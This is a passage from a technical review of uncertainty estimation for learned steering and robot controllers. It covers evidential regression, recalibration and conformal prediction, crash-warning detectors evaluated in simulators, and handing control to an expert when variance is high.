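$$\text{mean}=\gamma,\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

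The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, so $\nu$ acts like a number of observations. With $\nu=2$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=0.0024$, the aleatoric variance is 0.0012, the epistemic variance is 0.0006 and the total is 0.0018.

Averaging over all possible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution for the command. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of that distribution plus a penalty on the evidence, as *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) describes for a network that locates objects with car radar. The usual penalty grows with both the error and the predicted evidence, so large values of $\nu$ and $\alpha$ increase the loss more when the network is badly wrong.

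The likelihood can't determine how the total variance divides into its two parts, because the t-distribution depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. Changing them to $\nu=1$ and $\beta=0.0018$ leaves this quantity at 0.0036, and so gives exactly the same distribution of steering commands, but makes the two variances 0.0009 each. More driving data wouldn't help the likelihood distinguish the two versions, so the penalty and the details of training decide the split. Like a learned variance, $\nu$ is unconstrained on unfamiliar roads.

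The main attraction of evidential learning is its speed, which is why *ELLIPSE* uses it. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) compared dropout, ensembles and evidential regression with its own method in estimating depth from indoor photographs. It found that evidential regression separated good predictions from bad ones only to a limited extent, ensembles failed to distinguish errors among the least certain predictions, and dropout gave low uncertainty to some predictions with large errors.

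The ensemble's coverage in that test was 69.6% at one standard deviation, 92.8% at two and 97.6% at three, compared with 68.3%, 95.4% and 99.7% for a Gaussian. Coverage was close to Gaussian at one standard deviation, but errors beyond three were about nine times as common as a Gaussian predicts, and those errors matter most to a vehicle. Anyone using a steering network's variance for safety would want to check the wide intervals separately. These results are only indirect evidence on steering, because depth is not a control output, and they come from a paper that proposes a competing method.

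### Robot actions since 2025

The steering tests above date from 2018 to 2021 and used small networks that process one image at a time. Newer work on learned control often concerns robot arms, and it repeats the earlier view that ensembles are more reliable but require more computation. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), for example, cites evidence that ensembles are better calibrated than other methods on most measures, but need more training and memory and run more slowly. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares ensembles and dropout for robots that handle soft tissue, and cites dropout's single training run as its advantage.

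*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) applies an ensemble directly to control outputs, the actions of a laboratory robot trained on expert demonstrations. The robot follows the average of the networks' actions. The paper's hypothesis is that the networks' disagreement will grow in proportion to the mean squared error as the robot moves away from what the expert demonstrated. Hoffmann and Klein looked for this property in a steering network with dropout and didn't find it.

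The correlation that Römer and colleagues found between velocity disagreement and failure is coarser, because it compares whole tasks instead of single actions. Using more than two copies of the policy barely changed the correlation, probably because each task's figure averages over many decisions, which evens out chance errors. A variance computed from a handful of passes is more exposed to sampling error. Engineers can use these per-task averages to choose which tasks need more demonstrations. Vehicle control requires identifying risk from second to second, however, and a policy's uncertainty could rank whole tasks correctly while staying flat within each one.

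## Can a wrongly scaled variance be corrected?

An engineer can often correct a wrongly scaled variance, usually without retraining the network. The correction requires held-out frames, which are recorded frames that include the expert's steering angle but were not used in training. Controller A from the invented example is the easiest case, because multiplying its standard deviations by ten makes them match the errors.

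### One factor for all variances

With real data the right factor is unknown and has to come from the errors. Let $r_i$ be the steering error on held-out frame $i$, $\sigma_i$ the predicted standard deviation and $s$ the factor that multiplies every standard deviation. Up to a constant, the average heteroscedastic loss over $m$ frames is

$$L(s) = \log s + \frac{1}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

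Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

The best factor for scaling the variances is the average of the squared error divided by the predicted variance. In the earlier example of ten frames, every predicted standard deviation was 1 degree and the errors ranged from 0.2 to 3.0 degrees. The squared errors average 2.08, so the variances should be multiplied by 2.08 and the standard deviations by its square root, 1.44.

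| Interval | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 95% | 80% | 90% |

The improvement is overstated because the factor was tested on the same ten frames used to compute it. The formula is also sensitive to single frames. Suppose an eleventh frame has an error of 0.5 degrees and a predicted standard deviation of 0.05 degrees. Its ratio of squared error to predicted variance is 100, which raises the factor from 1.44 to 3.3 and more than doubles the width of every interval.

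Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, applied this repair to the sum of the dropout variance and the predicted variance. Across four medical data sets and three network designs, it multiplied the standard deviations by 1.26 to 3.98. Before the repair, the 90% intervals of one network that estimated children's ages from hand scans contained only about half the true ages. Afterwards, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the true values on every data set, though some intervals at lower confidence levels became too wide. Laves and colleagues attribute the underestimated variance to errors being smaller on the training images than on new ones. Stopping the training earlier would have avoided the problem but made the mean less accurate.

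A factor fitted to the predicted variance alone was larger in all twelve cases (6.07 instead of 3.50 in the most extreme case), so the dropout part had been making up some of the shortfall.

The result was milder for road images. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) scaled the variances of a network that locates cars and pedestrians. They grouped predictions with similar standard deviations and compared each group's predicted error with its actual error. Scaling by factors of 1.1 to 1.2 reduced the average gap from 13–25% to 5–8%.

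Multiplying every variance by the same factor cannot correct a constant error added to all of them, such as Michelmore and colleagues' oversized noise term. Dividing their variances by about 25,000 would give the right average size if the published figures share a unit, but the noise term would still hide the differences between frames. An engineer has to refit or remove it before rescaling.

### A curve from stated to observed coverage

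A single factor also can't correct every interval when the errors aren't Gaussian. If the 68% interval is right but large errors are too common, a factor that corrects the wider intervals makes the 68% interval too wide. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, instead learn a curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies.

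For each held-out frame, the engineer computes the probability that the network assigned to angles at or below the expert's. If the predicted distributions are right, 10% of the frames have a value below 0.1, 20% below 0.2, and so on. The engineer then fits a curve to the actual share at each stated level, using isotonic regression, which allows any shape that never falls. If only 80 of 100 expert angles lie below the stated 95% level, the curve maps that level to 80%. To get a true 95% level, the engineer uses the curve in reverse to find the stated level that 95 of the 100 angles lie below.

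Kuleshov and colleagues tested the recalibration curve on dropout networks with a fixed rate of 0.5. Calibration error fell on all eight small tabular data sets, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on one and from 0.163 to 0.065 on another. On all eight, it ended lower than for Concrete dropout or a deep ensemble, neither of which was recalibrated. On depth estimation, the error fell from 0.055 to 0.024. They fitted the curves on the training examples and noticed no significant overfitting, but they advise using separate data. A large steering network that nearly memorises its labels would need separate data.

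A flexible correction can also overfit the held-out data. Laves and colleagues tried a small neural network in place of the single scaling factor. On their smallest data set, with 600 calibration images, the network raised one model's calibration error from 0.11% to 0.36%, while the single factor raised it only to 0.15%.

Levi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that good coverage after fitting Kuleshov and colleagues' curve is no evidence that the original variances contained any information. They drew standard deviations at random, independently of the inputs, and fitted the curve to them. Stated and observed coverage then matched almost perfectly.

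### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on describing the whole distribution and asks only for an interval with a chosen coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that starts from a predicted mean and standard deviation. For an interval that may miss the expert's angle with probability $\alpha$:

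1. Compute the scaled error $|y_i-\mu_i|/\sigma_i$ on each of $n$ held-out frames.
2. Sort the scaled errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it $q$.
4. For a new frame, output the interval $\mu \pm q\,\sigma$.

In the ten-frame example, an 80% interval needs position $\lceil 11\times0.8\rceil = 9$, so $q$ is 2.1. The interval reaches 2.1 degrees to either side, compared with 1.28 before correction and 1.85 after scaling by one factor. A 95% interval would need position 11, but there are only ten frames. It takes at least 19 frames to get a 95% interval and at least 999 to get a 99.9% interval.

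If no two scaled errors are equal, the coverage satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(y \in \mu\pm q\,\sigma\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The guarantee holds even with non-Gaussian errors or a poor network, as long as the held-out frames and the new frame are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is when they are drawn independently from one distribution. The new frame's scaled error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so in the example it is among the nine smallest with probability 9/11, or about 82%.

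The guaranteed coverage is an average over both the choice of held-out calibration frames and the new frames, so an unlucky calibration set can give lower coverage. How useful the intervals are still depends on the variance. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the guarantee still holds but the intervals are useless.

### Repairs during training

The alternative is to train the network so that its variance needs less correction. For Monte Carlo dropout, Venkatesh and Thiagarajan (2019), in *Heteroscedastic Calibration of Uncertainty Estimators in Deep Learning*, run several dropout passes on every training example and put their mean and variance into the heteroscedastic loss. The loss then compares the variance of the passes with the error, which ordinary dropout training never does. This method lowered the calibration error on seven of eight tabular data sets,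 in one case from 1.955 to 0.151, but raised it on the eighth from 0.324 to 0.836. Venkatesh and Thiagarajan's claim that the variance still reflects only model uncertainty is doubtful, because the loss is lowest when the variance equals the whole squared error, including noise in the labels.

f-Cal, the method that checks scaled residuals across a batch, works with sums. Bhatt and colleagues draw $K$ residuals at random from a batch, divide each by its predicted standard deviation, and add up the squares. If the variances are right and the errors Gaussian, such sums follow a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $K$ and variance $2K$. The loss penalises the mismatch between many such sums and that distribution.

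On depth estimation from road images, f-Cal lowered the calibration error from 0.0239 to 0.0007, while the root-mean-square error rose slightly, from 2.85 to 2.91. Scaling by one factor left the calibration error at 0.0236 and worsened the negative log-likelihood, from 2.40 to 3.36. That factor was chosen for its likelihood on held-out images, so the test images may have differed from them. f-Cal reduced accuracy more in object detection, where the best-calibrated version lowered the detection score from 54.5 to 48.0. Bhatt and colleagues assume independent examples and low epistemic uncertainty, so f-Cal isn't meant for unfamiliar roads.

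### Calibrated predictions inside a planner

Better calibration matters only if it changes how the vehicle drives. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tests whether it does, using networks that predict where pedestrians will walk. A planner uses these predictions to steer a simulated robot through a crowd, but the predictions are not themselves control outputs.

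Each prediction is a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far the pedestrian's true position $x$ lies from the mean, in units of the predicted spread:

$$d^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Suppose a pedestrian's predicted position is off by 0.6 metres in one direction and 0.2 metres in the other, with predicted standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 metres. If the two directions are uncorrelated, $d^2 = 4+0.25 = 4.25$. If the predicted Gaussian is correct, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the share of cases below a value $c$ is $1-e^{-c/2}$. About 88% of pedestrians should therefore have a smaller $d^2$ than this one.

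The new loss compares the observed shares with $1-e^{-c/2}$ at many values of $c$ and sums the differences. Kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed distance with a narrow bump, makes the shares smooth enough for gradient descent. A second term penalises the error of the mean.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained four existing predictors on four pedestrian scenes, once with the usual negative log-likelihood and once with their loss. With their loss, calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed coverage over 100 levels) fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The robot's collision rate fell in ten, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The table averages the published results over the four predictors.

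| Scene | Planning runs per predictor | Calibration error, usual loss | Calibration error, new loss | Collision rate, usual loss | Collision rate, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 44 | 0.119 | 0.090 | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| HOTEL | 64 | 0.130 | 0.091 | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| ZARA | 108 | 0.134 | 0.053 | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| UNIV | 52 | 0.106 | 0.040 | 21.0% | 14.8% |

Collisions fell most in UNIV, the densest scene, where calibration error fell by more than half. The collision counts are small, however. The largest single improvement, from 29% to 15%, was a drop from 15 collisions to 8 in 52 runs. The runs also come in groups of four that share the same pedestrians, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

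More than calibration changed between the two versions. For one predictor on ETH, the collision rate fell from 20% to 9% although the average position error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. The robot took about twice as long to reach its goal, so it may have avoided people mainly by keeping well away from them. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also tuned the training settings for their own loss but kept the published settings for the usual one. They didn't test the simplest alternative, which is to train with the usual loss and then multiply the covariances by one factor.

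They object to conformal prediction because it needs a separate calibration set and doesn't improve the predicted regions. The need for extra data matters for small pedestrian data sets but less for a car that records thousands of frames an hour, so the second objection is harder to answer.

### What rescaling cannot repair

Multiplying every variance by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so it can't fix a dropout variance like the one Hoffmann and Klein measured, which had almost no relation to the steering error. The best factor for Controller B, with its constant 4.3 degrees, is almost exactly 1, so rescaling changes almost nothing. The recalibration curve and the conformal quantile also apply the same adjustment to every frame, so they can't fix the problem either.

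Coverage can also be correct on average but far too low in rare scenes. Suppose 98% of held-out frames show ordinary highway and 2% show roadworks at night. If coverage is 96% on the highway and 46% at the roadworks, overall coverage is 95%. An engineer can fit a separate factor or quantile for each kind of scene, but the vehicle then has to recognise the scene, and the rare kinds have the fewest frames for fitting.

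Neighbouring frames violate the exchangeability assumption. At 20 frames a second, ten minutes of driving gives 12,000 frames, but perhaps only one kind of weather and a few dozen bends. Holding out random frames makes this worse, because each one has near-copies in the training set, so its error will be too small. Holding out whole drives avoids this. One can also treat each drive as one example and use its largest scaled error as the score. If the drives are exchangeable, the resulting interval covers every frame of a new drive with the chosen probability, but it would be much wider, and a 95% guarantee would need at least 19 held-out drives.

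Even many separate drives with the expert at the wheel don't represent a road test, because of covariate shift. Neither the factor nor the quantile accounts for errors in places where the expert never drove. Slowing down when the variance is high changes the inputs further. Collecting calibration data while the network drives, as DAgger does for training data, would make the data more like a road test, but the engineer would have to repeat the collection after every substantial change to the controller. Adaptive conformal methods could also help by adjusting the interval during operation.

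Two of the experiments indicate how much less effective a correction can be when the inputs change. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained their newest predictor on three scenes and tested it on the fourth. With their loss, the average calibration error was 0.152, compared with 0.056 when training and test data came from the same scene. With the usual loss, the error was higher in both cases, at 0.196 and 0.109 respectively. Laves and colleagues tested a network trained on hand scans with images of breast tissue, and its rescaled dropout variance rose only slightly.

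## Does high variance give warning of a crash?

To be a useful warning, variance must rise early enough before a crash for someone to act, and false alarms must be rare enough that people don't learn to ignore them. Rescaling corrects the size of the variance but can't make it rise before a crash. Researchers have tested such warnings mostly in simulators, where crashes are harmless. Uncertainty from dropout often rose seconds before a crash, but it also rose often during safe driving.

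### The simulator study of 2018

Michelmore and colleagues tested both of their PilotNet variants, one that outputs a steering angle and one that chooses among steering classes, in Udacity's simulator. Of their 24,496 images, 8,037 came from Udacity, and they recorded the rest themselves.

They first used their 200 hand-marked angles to test whether uncertainty is higher where the predicted angle is wrong. They drew each angle as a straight line from the centre of the car, covering about three seconds of travel, and marked the angle unsafe if the line ended off the road. The area under the curve of hits against false alarms (AUC) is the chance that a random unsafe angle has a higher uncertainty than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

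The variance of the steering angle had an AUC of 0.64. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the passes of the class network, had an AUC of 0.77. At a threshold of 0.612, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe angles and 28% of the safe ones.

The gap between 0.64 and 0.77 is less certain than it looks. If 40 of the 200 angles were unsafe, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, and the gap is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. The two values also come from different networks, which may account for part of the gap. The straight line can also mislabel angles on bends, because a correct angle that the car will hold for only half a second may point off the road three seconds ahead.

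In the second test, the networks drove until they crashed. Michelmore and colleagues recorded the uncertainty one to six seconds before each crash and compared it with values recorded at the same intervals before moments of ordinary driving. Mutual information was most informative three seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at about 15 mph and had about 20 metres left to go. A threshold of 0.501 gave a true positive rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 28%.

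In the first five crashes, mutual information first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before the crash, and its clearest peak came between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before. These reported times are weak evidence of early warning. If 28% of ordinary frames are above the threshold, at least one crossing in any 7.5 seconds is very likely, so the time of the first crossing depends heavily on where the recording starts. In addition, an engineer can identify the clearest peak only after the crash.

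### False alarms at six frames a second

At the simulator's six frames a second, a false positive rate of 28% means about 100 alarms a minute during safe driving.

If the car crashed once every two minutes, a very high rate, only three of the 720 frames between crashes would fall within a quarter of a second of the three-second mark. The threshold would flag about two of these three frames and about 200 others, so roughly one alarm in 90 would be correct. If every alarm in the last five seconds before a crash counted as correct, and the 73% held throughout, the share would rise to about one in ten. The share would be lower for a car that crashed less often.

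Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If frames were independent, the probability of five successive false alarms would be $0.28^5$, or 0.17%, but that of five successive correct alarms would be only $0.73^5$, or 21%. But neighbouring frames look alike and alarms come in runs, so the rule would remove fewer false alarms and miss fewer crashes than it would if frames were independent. It would also delay the warning by two-thirds of a second.

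### Dropout against ensembles in bad weather

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) is a larger study in the same simulator. It tested dropout and deep ensembles on 265 recorded failures in which the car left the track. The networks had trained on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. The failures came from 21 laps in extreme conditions such as snow at night, 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow, and sunny laps driven by faulty networks. Earlier researchers had made these networks faulty on purpose, for example by training them inadequately.

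The thresholds came from sunny laps without failures:

1. Compute the uncertainty for every frame.
2. Divide the lap into windows and keep the highest value in each.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these values.
4. Set the threshold at a high percentile of the fitted curve.

Dropout worked best at the 99th percentile and the ensembles at the 99.9th. If the Gamma curve fits, these thresholds give 36 and 3.6 false alarms per hour of sunny driving with one-second windows. The higher threshold depends heavily on the fit because a lap gives only a few hundred windows, so the 99.9th percentile lies near or beyond the largest observed value.

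The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of failures that triggered an alarm), averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. SelfOracle is a detector that checks the camera image instead of the steering network.

| Method | Extreme weather, precision / recall | Milder weather, precision / recall | Faulty networks, precision / recall | Time per image |
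|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% | 12.8 ms |

According to the abstract, even small ensembles detect most failures without any false alarms. This holds for the ensemble of five with faulty networks, but more than half of its alarms in extreme weather were false. Dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but had far more false alarms, about three and a half for every correct one in extreme weather.

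Grewal and colleagues rank the methods by a score that hides much of this difference. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the score is

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R},$$

which weights recall much more heavily because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. If half of all windows preceded a failure, a detector that never stopped sounding would score 91%. Dropout scored 76% overall and SelfOracle 75%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

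Precision also depends on how often the car fails. Each of these laps contains several failures, and the same detector would have much lower precision on a road where failures are rare. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the false alarms come from sunny laps or from abnormal conditions. If they come from abnormal conditions, dropout's 22% suggests that its variance stays high throughout a snowy night, in safe stretches as well as before failures.

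Dropout's recall fell from 98% one second before a failure to 83% at three seconds, and the ensemble of five fell from 100% to 84%. In milder weather, recall at three seconds was only 63% for dropout and 70% for the ensemble. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds, or about 40 metres, was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph.

Running more dropout passes didn't help. With 128 passes, $F_3$ was 74%, so the false alarms have little to do with sampling error. A dropout pass and an ensemble pass each took roughly half a millisecond on an eight-core desktop processor, but the small ensemble was faster overall because it needed five passes instead of 32.

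The steering network that produced the variance was probably not the one driving. The failures came from existing recordings, while Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to compute the variances and kept only those that drove several laps without error. A network that drove well therefore seems to have processed the images from the failing car. A vehicle could carry a separate monitor of this kind, but the result is weaker evidence about whether a faulty controller's own variance would reveal its faults.

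### Detectors that check the input

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (two in this case) and then tries to rebuild it. The warning score is the average squared difference between the $n$ original pixel values $x_j$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat x_j$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2 .$$

SelfOracle's autoencoder, trained on sunny roads, reconstructs snowy ones poorly, so its score rises. In extreme weather, SelfOracle had higher precision than dropout or the ensembles of five and ten. It did poorly on faulty networks, where its recall was 82% one second before the failure but 41% three seconds before. Those laps were on a familiar, sunny road, so the images probably became unusual only once the car had begun to stray.

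ThirdEye, another detector in the comparison, uses heat maps of the pixels that most influence the steering. Across all failures it had a recall of 88% but a precision of 24%, and it took about 100 times as long per image as the ensembles.

An unusual image need not lead to a crash, because a controller may cope well with a road it has never encountered. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* therefore raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's sampled actions are widely spread. It sets the thresholds using 10 to 50 successful runs per task. Averaged over five tasks, this rule flagged 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. A rule that required only one of the two signs flagged every failed run but also 95% of successful ones.

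A stricter threshold reduced false alarms but missed more failures and delayed warnings. It flagged 16% of successful runs and caught 72% of failures instead of 91%, and the average alarm came 47% of the way through the longest allowed run instead of 30%. Summing the scores over a short window also reduced false alarms. When the method used only the current time step, isolated unfamiliar observations triggered alarms in most successful runs.

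*VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports a similar conflict between speed and accuracy for robot policies that follow written instructions. One of its two scores detects failures early, the other detects them more accurately, and only the combination was reliable across tasks.

Other detectors use the policy's own features. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a robot policy's internal activations to separate successful runs from failed ones. This requires examples of failure, which are expensive to collect with a real car. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) instead trains only on successful runs and treats failure as a sequence of unfamiliar inputs.

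### Newer policies

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* reports the best recent result for dropout. Its simulated cars receive the positions and speeds of their neighbours instead of camera images. The paper divides 113,000 episodes, each one car's drive, into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. The share of cars that collided, left the road or failed to finish rose steadily from 1.0% in the least uncertain group to 15.0% in the most uncertain.

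An alarm that flagged the most uncertain tenth of episodes would still be wrong 85% of the time. The paper's average rates for the three kinds of failure add up to about 3.6%, so the alarm would catch roughly 40% of all failures and flag about 9% of the safe episodes. The comparison also covers whole episodes, so a car's uncertainty may have risen only after it got into trouble, and the paper doesn't measure how much warning an alarm would give.

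The paper also reports a calibration error of 0.014 after fitting a curve that maps uncertainty to the probability of failure, but predicting the average failure rate for every episode would also give an error near zero. The fifteenfold difference in failure rates is much better evidence that the uncertainty is informative.

*LM-X* (2026) measures warning time on seven tasks with real robots. It predicts a variance for each action and raises an alarm when the variance jumps between time steps, so a variance that is high but steady doesn't trigger one. When a robot inserted a precision part, for example, the variance settled once the tip was in place, and the warning cleared. With thresholds that flagged 10% of successful runs, the average warning came 0.93 seconds before failure, or 1.54 seconds if the model had first been trained on a broad collection of data. False alarms in 10% of runs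 are far more tolerable than false alarms in 28% of frames, but a car at 30 metres per second would travel only 46 metres during the longer warning.

### Certain actions that lead to a crash

Steering variance describes the command for the current image, but a crash also depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a car is heading 2 degrees off the lane direction and the network keeps steering straight ahead. At 15 mph the car drifts sideways by 23 centimetres a second, so it crosses a one-metre margin in 4.3 seconds. The command is only slightly wrong at each moment, and all the dropout passes may give nearly the same one.

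*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) lists compounding errors among the reasons learned policies fail. The variance may rise only when the car reaches a position that is rare in the training data, and by then much of the time to react has passed.

A controller's estimated uncertainty can also be low when its action is plainly wrong. In *Centaur* (2025), the best uncertainty measure identified 62.8% of the frames in which a driving planner would fail. The paper shows one failure in which the planner was so confident that further training during the drive didn't change its path. *VLA-FAIL* describes robots that repeat the same action endlessly or fall back on a default action that doesn't suit the scene. Such a policy could have low variance throughout.

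Conversely, a high variance can be harmless. An error of several degrees may not matter on a wide, empty road, while half a degree can be too much beside a parked lorry. Steering variance does not measure the space around the car or, in a network that controls only steering, whether the car is going too fast for the next bend.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested whether variance identifies plans that lead to a collision. They used UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds, and counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. To estimate variance with dropout, they ran the planning part four extra times with a dropout rate of 0.1 and measured the spread of the paths' endpoints. The table gives the AUC on nuScenes (recorded drives) and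 NeuroNCAP (a simulator of dangerous situations).

| Warning score | nuScenes | NeuroNCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of endpoints, dropout | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Spread of endpoints, ensemble of 5 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Overlap of the plan with predicted paths of other road users | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Monitor trained on collisions | 0.90 | 0.87 |

In the simulator, dropout did no better than guessing, although with only 14 scenes the 95% interval for its AUC runs from 0.41 to 0.63. On the recorded drives, using ten passes instead of four raised the AUC only to 0.67. The test used a single dropout layer, so dropout throughout the planner might do better.

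The ensemble result suggests that the main problem is the quantity being measured. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.82 when each of the same five networks voted on whether its own plan overlapped another road user's predicted path. Five plans can agree closely on a path that runs into a bus, or spread over several safe paths.

Checking for overlap works only if the planner has detected the bus. Across four planners, between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. The trained monitor compares the plan with the predicted paths but also uses the planner's internal features, which may contain some information about undetected objects. On UniAD, it still missed most of these collisions at a false positive rate of 10%.

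Xiong and colleagues also counted each run of consecutive alarms as one alarm. With one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor caught between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. Their 50 minutes of test driving were too short to measure how many collisions the monitor would catch at a more acceptable rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

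## What can a vehicle do when the variance is high?

A vehicle can respond to high variance by handing control to an expert, switching to another network, sharing the steering with a person, slowing down or keeping further from obstacles. During training, it can also request the expert's help where the network's uncertainty is highest. Many alarms are false, so the response has to be acceptable even when it is unnecessary.

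### Handing control to the expert

In 2018, Lee and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert, a model predictive controller, and returned control to the expert whenever the total variance exceeded a threshold. The expert drives better than the network, but running an optimal controller all the time takes a lot of power and computation, and a human expert can't concentrate indefinitely.

Lee and colleagues learn the threshold by trial and error. The reward is one point for each time step that the network drives after a disturbance and none for the expert's steps. A successful run also earns a bonus of $T$ points, where $T$ is the number of steps in a full run. Without the points for the network's driving, the best threshold would be zero, because the car would hand over to the expert immediately and the expert nearly always succeeds. The network would then never drive.

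The search uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows a distribution of candidates around the best ones:

1. Draw a set of candidate thresholds from a Gaussian.
2. For each candidate, let the network drive until a disturbance occurs, and then until its variance exceeds the candidate.
3. Let the expert drive the rest of the run, and add up the points.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to the candidates with the most points, and start again.

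Suppose a run has 200 steps and the disturbance comes at step 100. A handover at step 110 that leads to success earns 10 + 200 = 210 points, and one at step 130 earns 230. If a handover at step 140 comes too late, the run earns only 40. A failed run can earn at most 100 points, so every successful run scores higher than any failed one, and the highest score goes to the latest handover that still succeeds.

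The reward therefore favours the highest threshold from which the expert can still recover. This leaves little margin for a faster car, a wetter road or an unlucky set of dropout masks. The procedure also does not use the variance from before the disturbance, so false alarms in ordinary driving do not lower the reward.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated cart that has to swing up a hinged pole and balance it. In one version, the network received exact positions and speeds, and the cart's mass suddenly fell from 1.0 to 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1. In the other, the network worked from greyscale images, and a new object appeared in them. In both versions, the search found thresholds that let the expert take over in time.

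The variance grew with the size of the new object. In trials with colour images, it was also extremely sensitive to the object's colour, which is why Lee and colleagues switched to greyscale. Since colour affects the variance but not whether the pole is about to fall, a threshold learned with one object may not suit another.

In the driving test, a simulated one-fifth-scale car travelled at 5 metres per second while the network steered from the left camera. When an unfamiliar obstacle came into view, the variance rose and the expert took over in time to avoid it. The paper plots successful and failed runs but gives no crash rate. Lee and colleagues admit that the variance rose "far later than would be ideal", and the car travels 2.5 metres in each half-second of delay. They suggest models that carry uncertainty forward in time, so that the warning could come before the car reaches the difficult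 place.

### Switching to another network

A vehicle with several sensors can use one network as the fallback for another. In 2019, Lee and colleagues presented a small car with one network for satellite positioning (GPS) data and one for each of two cameras. The car followed whichever network had the lowest total variance. The aim was to tolerate a failed sensor without having to define in advance what a failure looks like.

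With working sensors, each network alone could drive until the batteries ran out. After four laps, Lee and colleagues disturbed the inputs by shifting the GPS position so that the car appeared to be off the track and drawing rows of grey bars across the camera images. Each network crashed promptly in all ten of its trials.

The combined system completed three 17-lap runs without a crash. The table gives the share of time the car followed each network.

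| Laps | Disturbed sensor | GPS network | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, 7–8, 11–12 | None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| 5–6 | GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| 9–10 | Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| 13–14 | Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

The noise was intermittent, so a disturbed network could still be a good choice at some moments. But the system reacted much more strongly to GPS faults than to camera faults. Noise raised the GPS network's variance by orders of magnitude but only doubled the left camera network's.

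Only 18 of the 51 laps had any noise. In the laps with camera noise, the car could keep following the GPS network, which it already preferred. The hardest case would be a GPS fault together with a fault in one camera, and the table doesn't include it. The experiment is good evidence that the rule can handle a GPS fault, but weaker evidence that it can handle camera faults.

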